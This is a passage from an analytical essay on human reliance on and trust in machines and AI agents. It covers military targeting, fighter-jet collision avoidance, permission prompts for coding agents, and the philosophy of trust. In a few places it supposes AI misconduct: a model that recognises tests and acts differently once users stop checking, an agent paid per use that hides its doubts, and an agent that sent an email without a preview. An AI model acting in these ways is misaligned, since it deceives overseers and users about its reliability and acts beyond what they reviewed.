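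Investigators have raised a similar concern about the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on software from Palantir. That day, two American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, and at least 123 of the victims were children, according to a Bloomberg investigation.

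*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises what officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg. They said the causes of the strike included flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

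The Pentagon began an investigation in March but had not released its findings by 26 November, so AI's role in the strike remains unresolved. Palantir's statement and the officials' account could both be true, because software can correctly process an outdated record of a military site and still recommend the wrong building. In that case, the failure lies with whoever supplied the record or did not check it.

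The retired US general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, as EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports. Even if he is right, overreliance was still possible. A human also gave the order that led to the F/A-18's destruction, and humans approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. It matters more how long the person had, what other information they could see and whether they could say no without having to justify it.

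### Trust, fatigue or lack of an alternative

People may rely on a machine too much without trusting it too much, and it can be hard to tell whether trust is the reason. In February 2026, Anthropic interpreted users' growing use of automatic approval as a sign of trust, but in August it interpreted their approval of nearly every prompt as a sign of habit. Either trust or habit could lead a user to turn the prompts off.

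Fatigue seems to explain why users approve permission prompts better than trust does. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual commands. If they approved commands because they trusted the agent's judgement in general, they should not reject so many of its plans. The comparison is imperfect, because a user can reject a harmless plan just because she wants something else. But it suggests that people will refuse requests when they are worth reading and don't come every minute. Asking a tired user to trust the agent more would not make her read the prompts, but showing her fewer, only for commands that could do damage, might.

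Fatigue explains the analysts' behaviour less well, since they had only a few decisions to make in about an hour. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), none of trust in AI, experience, education or self-rated expertise reliably changed how far they followed the agent, although 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. A simpler explanation is that the agent offered a good argument for one option and nobody offered one for the other. In 39 per cent of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should give the best case for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before giving their own. Analysts could then make more of the decisions themselves without trusting the agent any less.

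In war, people may follow a machine because they have nothing else to go on. A Patriot crew with seconds to decide and no other view of the sky can doubt the screen and still fire. In their account of Minab, the officials mention both overreliance on AI and staff cuts. If the analysts who would once have spent hours checking a target have gone, the remaining officers cannot make up for that lost work by being more sceptical. Former US officials told Newsweek that the AI systems in the war largely did what their programmers intended, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Those people would not be helped by trusting the systems more, and trusting them less would help only if commanders also gave people the time, information and authority to stop a strike.

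These studies are all limited as evidence against the bottleneck claim because they look at people who already have the machine in front of them, and the claim is partly about people who refuse to start. Anthropic's trial includes some people who refused. Of the 61 analysts recruited, 11 chose to work without AI, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). IT之家 reports that 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The analyses done without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 65.

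The 11 chose to work without the agent rather than being assigned to, so they may have been weaker programmers or less interested in the task. But if the agent accounts for even half of that gap, they lost a great deal of accuracy by refusing it. If they refused because they distrusted AI, "trust it more" would have been good advice for them. The other 50 already trusted the agent and needed a reason to ask it about the option it had not recommended.

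## What makes people more willing to rely on machines, and what it costs

Advice to trust AI more might have helped the 11 analysts who refused to use the agent, but it would have made the other 50 even less likely to question it. Anyone who wants people to rely more on a machine therefore has to measure how much more often they accept its output when it is right and how much more often they accept it when it is wrong.

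Suppose a machine is right 90 per cent of the time, and a new display makes people accept its output 20 percentage points more often in both cases. If accepting a correct output gains 1 and accepting a wrong one loses 5, the display gains 0.9 × 0.2 × 1, or 0.18 per task, and loses 0.1 × 0.2 × 5, or 0.10. The net change is +0.08. If a wrong acceptance loses 10 instead, the net change is −0.02. When acceptance rises by *u* for correct outputs and by *v* for wrong ones,

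**change per task = *p* × *u* × gain − (1 − *p*) × *v* × loss.**

A method that raises *u* and *v* equally only persuades people. In this example, it improves the average result as long as a wrong acceptance loses less than 9. But in that case, if people can't tell the machine's mistakes from its successes, their organisation would do even better to let the machine act without asking them. A method informs people if it helps them tell mistakes from successes. A display that raised acceptance by 10 percentage points when the machine was right and lowered it by 20 when it was wrong would add 0.29 per task, even if a wrong acceptance lost 10.

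The effect on wrong outputs is harder to measure because this machine produces only ten in 100 tasks. Many studies measure neither effect and report only how much people say they trust the machine.

### A fighter jet that takes the controls

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which saved the unconscious F-16 student in May 2016, is the fullest case of people coming to rely on such a machine outside a laboratory. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes how it works. The system locates the jet on a digital terrain map, projects its path and compares that path with a profile it builds of the ground nearby. If the path meets the ground, the system waits until nearly the last moment, then rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

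Engineers used test flights to learn how long the automatic recovery system should wait before pulling up. Pilots flew towards the ground, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety. They considered an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would clear the ground.

Earlier designs had used height instead of time. A jet descending at 200 metres per second covers 300 metres in 1.5 seconds, while one descending at 40 metres per second covers only 60. A system with a fixed margin of 300 metres would take over from the slower jet 7.5 seconds early, and the pilot would soon want to switch the system off.

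Pilots had already switched off older systems that only gave warnings, because too many of the warnings were unnecessary. A warning also can't help a pilot who is unconscious or has lost track of which way is up. A Pentagon study in 2005 and 2006 found that fighters were flying into the ground as often as before, even though the services had added many warning systems.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots, who cared most about avoiding false alarms. The designers had similar priorities: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, and only then avoid a collision. Collision avoidance can reasonably come last, even in a safety system, because the system can't prevent collisions if pilots turn it off.

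Joseph Lyons, an Air Force psychologist who studied squadron pilots, told Air University that they initially "did not really like" a system that takes full control of the aircraft. Brill, Rupert and Swanberg (2017), in *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths*, describe fierce resistance to it.

Distrust doesn't explain all of the 30 years between the first research in 1984 and the system's entry into service in 2014. According to Niedober and colleagues, the Air Force treated it as a support system for other tests until 1997. In 1996, after US funding for the work ran out, the engineers looked for foreign partners and found Sweden. The project gained momentum only after the US defence secretary ordered the armed services in 2003 to halve their accidents.

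By the time pilots received the system, it had a good test record. It had made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. By the rule of three, this puts its failure rate below about one in 560, at least in conditions like those of the tests. Even so, many squadron pilots were unconvinced. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises what happened to their trust between 2015 and 2018:

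| Year of study | F-16 pilots surveyed | Interviewed | Trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high, nearly everywhere | About 34% |

The activation rate is probably the share of pilots who had experienced an automatic recovery. In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, early errors had made them uncertain, and some units flew with it off. By the third year, the system was part of their training, and they had practised with a button that triggers the same recovery on demand, so they knew what it would feel like.

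Pilots' moderate trust in the first year may have been warranted. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) concluded in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* from that year's interviews that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately, with a healthy scepticism. A pilot who has heard about early errors and doesn't yet know their cause has good reason to be cautious. In the second year, pilots became more concerned about a new kind of nuisance activation. By the third year, engineers had a fix on the way, and pilots understood when the problem would occur.

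Lyons calls a video of the student's rescue the tipping point. One rescue is much weaker evidence of reliability than 1,670 successful tests, so the video seems to have persuaded pilots more than it informed them. It did settle whether the system would work on an ordinary training flight with an unconscious pilot, which the tests had left in doubt. But a video of one bad failure might have reduced pilots' trust just as much, and it would have been just as poor a guide to the failure rate.

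The rescues, the training and the engineering fixes came in the same three years, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The number of pilots surveyed also fell by almost half, and those who stopped answering may have been less enthusiastic.

Relying on the system has saved lives. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, credits it with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Two of those rescues were over Nevada in 2020. Both pilots woke during the recovery and helped to pull up, but the Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* that they would have pulled up too late without the system. Israel is about to install it on its F-16s, and the US Navy will fit it to two types of jet, according to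 Aviation Week.

Pilots who trust the system this much may take more risks. It shows two arrowheads on the pilot's display, which move toward each other as a recovery approaches. Test pilots liked them because they made the system predictable. Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots could also use them to fly closer to the ground than they would have dared before, and Ho and colleagues found signs in the first year that the arrowheads might change how pilots flew. By the third year, squadrons had built them into training for strafing, in which a pilot dives at a target on the ground. The arrowheads may make strafing safer, or pilots may cancel out the added safety by pulling out later. Counting rescues can't show which, because if a pilot flew lower because of the arrowheads and then needed rescuing, the rescue would still count as a success for the system.

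### Pilots and AI dogfighters

The collision system takes over for only a few seconds. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted to learn through its Air Combat Evolution programme whether pilots would leave an AI system in control throughout a dogfight. According to Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*, University of Iowa researchers wanted to know when pilots trusted the AI and when they took back the controls.

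Researchers working for DARPA measured pilots' trust through their physical responses rather than relying on questionnaires. They put pilots in a two-seat L-29 training jet, where a safety pilot carried out the AI's commands while cockpit sensors recorded the other pilot's responses. *Automating Flight Control* reports that DARPA also considered tracking where pilots pointed their heads and the distance travelled between human interventions, a measure used by developers of self-driving cars. A pilot who keeps looking up from other work to watch the AI presumably trusts it less than one who doesn't. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021) describes how another contractor, SoarTech, modelled pilots' trust and tested a display meant to show them how trustworthy the AI was.

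These measures usefully record what pilots do, but they cover only half of the two-sided test unless researchers also record how well the AI is flying. A pilot who never looks up is relying on the AI well if it makes no mistakes, but badly if it is about to hit something. In the DARPA-funded study *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell gave pilots other tasks to do during combat manoeuvres, with and without a system that managed their attention. With the system, pilots performed better, trusted more and had a lower mental workload. The rise in trust is good news only if they still looked up when they needed to.

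In April 2024, officials announced that AI had flown dogfights in a real jet, the X-62A, a modified F-16. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. This is evidence that the AI flew safely, but it doesn't show whether pilots would step in at the right moment. Officials refused to tell Breaking Defense (2024) how often the AI had won, citing national security. A squadron pilot who isn't shown the results can be persuaded to trust such a system, but has little evidence for judging how much to trust it.

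The Air Force wants trust of this kind for uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in 2025, and in February 2026 AIAA reported that both were awaiting a possible production order. A YFQ-42A crashed that April, and General Atomics' president blamed a fault in a newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

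PsyPost describes research on the "pull-down effect", in which one unreliable drone lowers people's trust in every drone in a group. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the drones have in common. If they all run the same faulty autopilot, a pilot who distrusts the whole group after one crash is right. If the others come from a different company and run different software, she should lower her trust in them much less. A display showing which drones share the failed part would help her tell the difference, unlike a general assurance that the fleet is safe.

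### Adjustable outputs, human-like design and apologies

Some methods make people more willing to use a machine without telling them anything about it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had found that people abandon a forecasting model after seeing it make mistakes. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they tested whether people would use a model more if they could adjust its forecasts. Participants forecast students' test scores for money and chose between a statistical model's forecasts and their own. About a third chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles. In a further study, a limit of two percentiles worked about as well as a limit of ten.

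Participants who could adjust the model's forecasts earned more, because the model forecast better than they did and more of them used it. They also became more likely to believe that the model was better, although being able to adjust a forecast is no evidence of that. A 2023 replication by Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova largely confirmed the main result. It also found that people were more willing to use an algorithm when they could choose its type, but not when they could choose which information it used.

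Letting people adjust a forecast makes them more willing to rely on it, and in these experiments relying on it was sensible. But someone who can change a forecast by only two percentiles can't correct one that is wrong by 30. If she can change it by any amount, adjusting it helps only when she knows which forecasts are bad. Allowing small adjustments can also make it less clear who is responsible for a mistake. A manager who can change an AI system's recommended sentence, price or dose by only 2 per cent has still approved the result, and may be blamed for an error too large for her to correct.

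Giving a machine human features has a similar effect. In a 2014 experiment by Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley, people in a driving simulator trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, Iris, and a human voice than when it drove the same way without them. They also blamed it less for a crash caused by another driver. The voice made the car no safer, so a worse car would have gained just as much extra trust from it.

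The effect of human features on trust may not last. *Whether to trust* (Frame, Stothart and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found people's stated trust in robots starts high and falls as they see how the robots perform, while trust in AI without a body starts low and grows. Human features also don't always change people's decisions, and the warm manner tested in *Personalized to Persuade* did not change them.

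A well-timed apology can restore trust after a machine fails, as it did for the robot that led people out of a building, but trust is harder to restore after repeated failures. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, had 240 people work with a simulated robot that made three mistakes. After each one, the robot apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. None of these responses fully restored people's view of the robot's trustworthiness after repeated mistakes.

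People should respond that way if they are learning how reliable the machine is. A promise to improve is useful only if the machine has changed, and a user can't verify that from the promise. "I took the wrong turning because my map of this floor is out of date" is more useful than "I'm sorry" because the user learns not to follow the robot on this floor and is given no reason to doubt it elsewhere.

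### Explanations and uncertainty

Explanations should inform people by letting them accept a machine's good reasoning and reject its bad reasoning. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested this by asking participants to classify beer and book reviews as positive or negative and to answer questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, which left room for each to correct the other.

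People did better with the AI than without it, but they did no better when it explained its answers than when it gave only its answers and its confidence in them. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so *u* and *v* in the two-sided test both rose. An AI can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer, and someone who couldn't answer the question herself may not see what is wrong with those reasons.

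Sadler, Battiste and colleagues found similar results in aviation. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, they asked pilots to use an automated planner to find airports for aircraft that had to divert. When the planner showed more of its reasoning, pilots trusted it more and were less likely to check its recommendations. Checking less saves time if the planner is right. But if it has missed a closed runway, a detailed explanation of how it accounted for the weather may make the pilot less likely to check whether the runway is open.

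Explanations help more when they make the answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. An explanation reduced overreliance when it made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. This agrees with the rule for checking, by which a good explanation lowers *k*, the effort a check takes, or raises *d*, the share of errors the check catches. A route drawn on the maze does both, because anyone can see where it crosses a wall. A paragraph on why the route seemed promising doesn't make the route easier to check or help people catch more errors.

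A review by Vaccaro and colleagues of people working with AI found no significant effect on performance from giving people explanations or telling them how confident the AI was. Because this result is an average, explanations may have helped in some tasks and done harm in others.

Language models can also express doubt in words. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, gave people medical questions and answers from an AI system. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. But doubt informs people only if the system expresses it more often on answers that are likely to be wrong. A system that hedged every answer would lower *u* and *v* together. An agent paid for being used, like the one in *The Confidence Game*, also has a reason to hide its doubts.

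### Forced reflection and practice with failures

If people accept explanations without thinking about them, designers can try to make them think. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to replace the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a meal. An AI system suggested an answer and explained it. Some people had to decide for themselves before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked.

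These obstacles reduced overreliance compared with showing only the suggestion and its explanation, but did not eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective designs least. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thought, who are probably not the ones who most need the help.

The obstacle's unpopularity matters outside the laboratory, where people can often turn it off. Most Claude Code users have disabled at least some of its permission checks, and a 30-second wait before every command would drive away many of the rest. An organisation could reserve the obstacle for a few serious decisions, but even then it would not guarantee independent judgement. In Anthropic's trial, analysts often switched to the agent's position after taking their own.

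Training takes more time before the work starts but less during it. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Jennifer Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who were only told that it could fail. But some people still followed a wrong diagnosis, and the groups were very small.

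Training of this kind works best when it teaches people where a machine fails. For example, a drone might identify vehicles correctly in 90 of 100 cases, with two mistakes in 80 daytime cases and eight in 20 night-time cases. As before, accepting a correct identification gains 1, accepting a wrong one loses 10, and rejecting any identification scores 0.

| What the operator does | Correct acceptances | Wrong acceptances | Total |
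|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 10 | −10 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts by day, rejects at night | 78 | 2 | +58 |

An operator who learns only that the drone makes mistakes may reject everything, like the people who abandoned the forecasting model. Rejecting everything is slightly better than accepting everything, but an operator who learns that most of the mistakes happen at night does far better. The best part of the proposal that soldiers should act as handlers and take part in a system's training is that they would see the conditions in which it performs poorly.

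To train operators on a machine's failures, trainers must know those failures in advance or at least be able to provoke them. An operator who has practised only with night-time errors may become too confident by day and miss a new kind of daytime failure that a less experienced, more suspicious colleague would have caught.

### Previews and reversible actions

AI agents pose a further problem, because they can act before anyone has looked at what they plan to do. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science students to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students rated each task from 1 to 5:

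| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students raised the concern that the agent sent the email without showing it to them first. One had told the agent to send the message once it was written, but still thought a person should review it first. Pochampally and colleagues call it "delegation regret" when someone is content with the agent's work but wishes it had asked before acting.

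Pochampally and colleagues had expected the assignment check to matter most, since handing in the wrong file could lose a student marks. But the agent only recommended a file, which the student could open before submitting, while nobody could take back the email once it was sent. They therefore suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, rather than when the stakes are high.

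The two tasks also differed in other ways, as the researchers acknowledge. The students thought the agent did its worst work on the email, so some of their lack of trust may have been a response to quality. Quality is a weaker explanation for why they wanted a preview, because they rated the schedule as the next least successful task yet had little wish for the agent to ask before making one.

Their preferences fit the rule for checking. Suppose the agent gets 95 per cent of tasks right, and a preview takes 1 unit of effort and catches half of the agent's mistakes. If a bad email does 100 units of harm on the same scale, the preview prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 100, or 2.5 units, so it is worth having. If finding the wrong file does 5 units of harm, the preview prevents only about 0.13 units, and the student is right not to want it.

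Fifteen of the 20 students asked for better previews, but Pochampally and colleagues did not test whether previews would improve the students' decisions. A preview informs people only if they read it and can recognise a mistake. Pochampally and colleagues cite a study by Virk and Liu in which people who were not programmers often missed serious flaws in an AI's analysis of code, even after a warning that it made mistakes. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw in approval prompts, which are a kind of preview. An email to a professor should be easier to check, because the student knows what she wants to say and won't have just checked dozens of others.

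Making an action reversible relies less on the user's attention at one moment. If the mail program holds each message for ten minutes, a student who notices a mistake in that time only has to cancel the message. In the example at the start of this section, a display that persuaded people to accept everything 20 points more often did harm when a wrong acceptance lost 10 and good when it lost 5. An undo button that halved the average loss would turn that harm into a benefit without making the machine more reliable or the user better at judging it. However, somebody has to notice the mistake while it can still be undone.

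### Measuring a leap of faith

Researchers can judge all these methods more easily if they can see how far people go beyond what they already have reason to believe. Frame and colleagues tried to measure this for machine learning, which finds patterns experts may not have seen. They call the step from what an expert would advise to what the model advises a "leap of faith".

Ten healthy adults aged 40 to 55 spent three months using a system meant to improve their sleep. It recorded habits such as drinking coffee and seeing daylight, and participants checked that their data looked right. Two programs then ranked the changes each person could make. One followed rules that sleep experts had approved and gave most weight to the habits furthest from recommended practice. The other was a machine-learning model that gave most weight to the habits that best predicted that person's sleep. A grid showed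 both rankings, so participants could see where the programs agreed and where they would have to rely on the model alone.

Frame and colleagues scored each participant's chosen changes by dividing the average priority the model gave them by the average priority the rules gave them. One participant's changes averaged 2.5 from the model and 2.25 from the rules, a ratio of 1.1. Another's averaged 0.5 and 2, a ratio of 0.25, so that participant leaned heavily on the experts. Only two of the ten participants had a ratio above 1, or three when the researchers excluded changes that people failed to make.

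The method has an advantage over a questionnaire because it counts what people chose and did. A further measure compares the model's scores with improvements in sleep to assess whether trust was deserved. Across the ten people, the scores for changes they had made accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in how much their total sleep improved.

That figure is less impressive than it looks. Changes that people didn't make counted as zero, so people who made more of their changes tended to score higher. They may have slept better because they tried harder, regardless of what the model advised. The model's ranking also reflected which habits predicted sleep, and a habit can predict poor sleep without causing it. For example, someone may drink more coffee because she slept badly the night before.

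The ratio can also reflect convenience rather than trust. Cutting out an afternoon coffee is easier than spending more of a working day outdoors, so a person may choose to skip the coffee without having an opinion about either program. To find out whether relying on the model was worthwhile, researchers would need to randomly assign people to follow one program or the other on changes where the two disagreed. If those who followed the model slept better, the next participants would have more evidence for relying on it and could take less on faith.

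## Whether it is reasonable to trust a machine beyond the evidence

The first person in a sleep trial like that has to follow the model's advice before anyone knows whether it works, and the first users of any machine are in much the same position. They trust it beyond the evidence if they depend on it more than its tests, proofs and track record justify. Philosophers have argued for decades that trust between people can reasonably go beyond the evidence, and some of their reasons might also apply to machines.

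### Whether people can trust a machine at all

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance. She described trust as reliance on another's goodwill, which exposes the person who trusts to betrayal. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not on his goodwill towards them. Reliance can also outlast trust. After someone has poisoned food in the local shop, customers with nowhere else to go still buy their food there, perhaps relying on a new security guard to deter the poisoner.

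*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applied this distinction to AI, in reply to a European Commission expert group that wanted people to be able to trust AI. On the accounts of trust that Ryan accepts, to trust someone is to have confidence in them, think them competent, be vulnerable to their actions, risk being betrayed by them, and believe that they act from goodwill or a sense of obligation. Ryan argues that AI can meet the first three conditions but not the last two, because it feels nothing and cannot be held responsible for what it does. In an example he takes from the philosopher Herman Tavani, a robot chauffeur refuses to drive through a red light when its owner's wife needs to get to hospital. The owner feels let down, but Tavani concedes that accusing the robot of betrayal would be unfair, since it could only do what it was programmed to do.

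Ryan concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, and *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion for medicine. Ryan was writing about systems built for limited tasks. Today's AI agents can do far more, but that does not refute his argument, which depends on whether a system can feel and be held responsible. He also worries that a company could use talk of "trustworthy AI" to shift the blame for an accident onto its product.

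Baier's test was looser than the one later philosophers took from her. She wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that most of the literature has ignored the second half of the phrase. People might say that their car let them down when it wouldn't start, but few would say that it betrayed them.

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen goes further and describes a kind of trust that doesn't require goodwill from whatever is trusted. We trust something in this sense when we rely on it without stopping to ask whether it will work. A novice climber depends completely on his rope but keeps worrying about it and telling himself that it will hold, while an experienced climber concentrates on the rock and doesn't think about the rope. Nguyen noticed the same difference after another driver swerved across the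 road and hit him head-on. He relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of them, but he could no longer put them out of his mind.

Nguyen argues that people can feel betrayed even by objects, as some earthquake survivors have felt betrayed by the ground. He compares this to feeling betrayed when one's memory fails or one's hands shake. In each case, something a person had come to treat as part of herself has stopped working. He presents this kind of trust as one form among several, and does not claim that anyone can blame the ground.

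The two accounts are compatible, but Nguyen's is more useful for a human-machine team because it concerns what people do with their attention. Nobody can question everything, so people save effort by settling some questions and not reopening them without a strong reason. This fits the rule that a check is not worth making when its burden outweighs its benefit. But people who resist small doubts also resist early signs of trouble, which is risky with a machine that changes. Nguyen remarks that someone wondering about an old climbing rope needs to know what it has been through, and learns little from the manufacturer's good intentions. A pilot whose autopilot software has just been updated needs the same kind of information.

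### Well-placed trust

People can adopt an unquestioning attitude toward machines after years of testing or for no reason at all, so being able to trust them this way does not show that people should do it more often. The philosopher Onora O'Neill wrote in *How to trust intelligently* (2013) that "nobody sensible simply wants more trust." In her view, sensible people want to trust those who deserve it and mistrust those who don't.

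In her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill added that trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if it is well placed, although misplaced trust can be worth a lot to a swindler. She also warned against treating other people's trust as evidence. If an advertisement claims that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong, she answers that "they jolly well can". By the same reasoning, telling soldiers how many others use a drone gives them very little reason to use it themselves.

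O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, argues that people need trust because every guarantee is incomplete: "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." Auditors can check the accounts, for example, but somebody then has to trust the auditors. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, similarly argues that a basic trust in people, objects and our own senses comes before the ability to form justified beliefs. An engineer testing a drone has to take her eyes and instruments more or less for granted.

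These arguments support trusting a machine beyond proof, but not beyond the evidence. Airline passengers go beyond proof, as the pilots over Colorado did, but they have the aircraft's tests and certificate as evidence. The engineer has to trust her instruments to test the drone, but the tests give her evidence about the drone, so she doesn't have to take it on trust too.

### Deciding to trust

The case for trusting beyond the evidence comes mostly from dealings between people. In a 1994 article, the philosopher Richard Holton discussed a drama-class exercise in which someone stands in a circle of people, closes her eyes and falls backwards for them to catch her. Holton argued that she can decide to trust them even if she is very unsure that they will catch her. *The Practical Rationality of Trust* quotes another of his cases, in which a shopkeeper discovers that a new employee has just been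 convicted of petty theft and has to decide whether to trust him with the till. Holton thinks that she can decide to trust him without first believing that he is honest.

One reason a shopkeeper might trust an employee beyond the evidence is to make him more trustworthy. H. J. N. Horsburgh called this therapeutic trust in *The ethics of trust* (1960). If the shopkeeper leaves the employee alone with the till, he may behave honestly because she has relied on him to. In *Trust, hope and empowerment* (2008), the philosopher Victoria McGeer explains how this could work through hope. The shopkeeper's hope shows the employee what he could become and gives him some of the confidence he needs to become it. This hope need not be naive. In a later talk, *Hope Isn't Blind*, McGeer distinguishes blind hope from a practical kind that faces the chance of disappointment.

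Some people also trust strangers because they think it is the right thing to do. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer conclude this in *Trust Versus Rationality* from economic games in which players make themselves vulnerable to a stranger more often than self-interest can explain.

The sociologist Guido Möllering thinks every act of trust involves a leap. Even good reasons stop short of certainty, so in his account people who trust suspend the remaining doubt and act as if all will be well. This describes trusting well but does little to justify it. The account applies both to boarding an airliner, where very little doubt remains, and to handing a new AI agent the company's bank account, where a lot does, so it cannot show how much doubt is too much.

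Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, argues that no one can fully trust for reasons like the shopkeeper's. Full trust, for her, includes believing that the other person will do what you trust them to do. Nobody can believe something just because believing it would be useful, so nobody can fully trust for that reason either. Suppose you and a friend have agreed to meet for dinner, and you hear that all her other friends are celebrating somewhere else that evening. You doubt that she will come, but you decide to trust her and go to the restaurant anyway. If she turns up and you tell her this, she may well be more hurt by your doubt than impressed by your decision.

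Hieronymi calls this weaker thing "entrusting". The more a person needs the value of trust to make up for a lack of confidence, the more she is entrusting and the further she falls short of full trust. Someone who believes the circle will catch her can dismiss her fear as irrational, but someone who is only taking a chance on it has good reason to be afraid.

Her argument depends on a stricter idea of trust than Holton's, or than the willingness to depend that most automation researchers mean by the word. She does not say that entrusting is wrong. Entrusting is an action, and a person can have excellent reasons to act even when they doubt the action will succeed. Her objection therefore counts against telling soldiers to feel confident in a drone because the army needs them to, but not against asking them to use it despite their doubts if there is a good reason to take the risk.

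### What changes when a person or a machine is trusted

Therapeutic trust is reasonable when it makes the person who receives it more trustworthy. Suppose the shopkeeper should leave the employee with the till only if he is at least 97 per cent likely to be honest on a given day. If he is 95 per cent likely to be honest when she watches him and 99 per cent likely when she trusts him, she should trust him, because her trust helps to make him honest enough. Her trust may not even go beyond the evidence if she knows from experience that people in his position usually respond this way.

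A machine that is right 95 per cent of the time is normally just as accurate whether its user is hopeful or suspicious. The other personal reasons for trust do not apply to machines either. Checking a navigation system does not hurt it, and the user does not owe it a chance to prove itself.

There are partial exceptions. A team's failure rate can depend on trust even when the machine's does not. For example, a nervous driver who grabs the wheel halfway through an automatic manoeuvre may cause the accident she feared. Machines also improve when engineers learn from failures in service. That requires people to use the machine and report what went wrong, and users who have stopped questioning it will report less.

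Trust also affects the company behind the machine. A supplier with trusting customers might feel obliged to live up to their trust, as Horsburgh would hope, or might spend less on testing because they will buy anyway. A supplier that earns a fee for every use has the same reason to exaggerate as the AI agent in *The Confidence Game*, and may not respond to trust as the shopkeeper's employee does. An AI model that can recognise a test might also behave differently once its user stops checking, and there is no good reason to assume that it would behave better.

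### Using a machine to find out about it

One argument for trusting people beyond the evidence also applies to machines, because it does not require the machine to respond to anything. Using a machine a little can be worthwhile for what people learn from it, even when each use, taken alone, is expected to do more harm than good.

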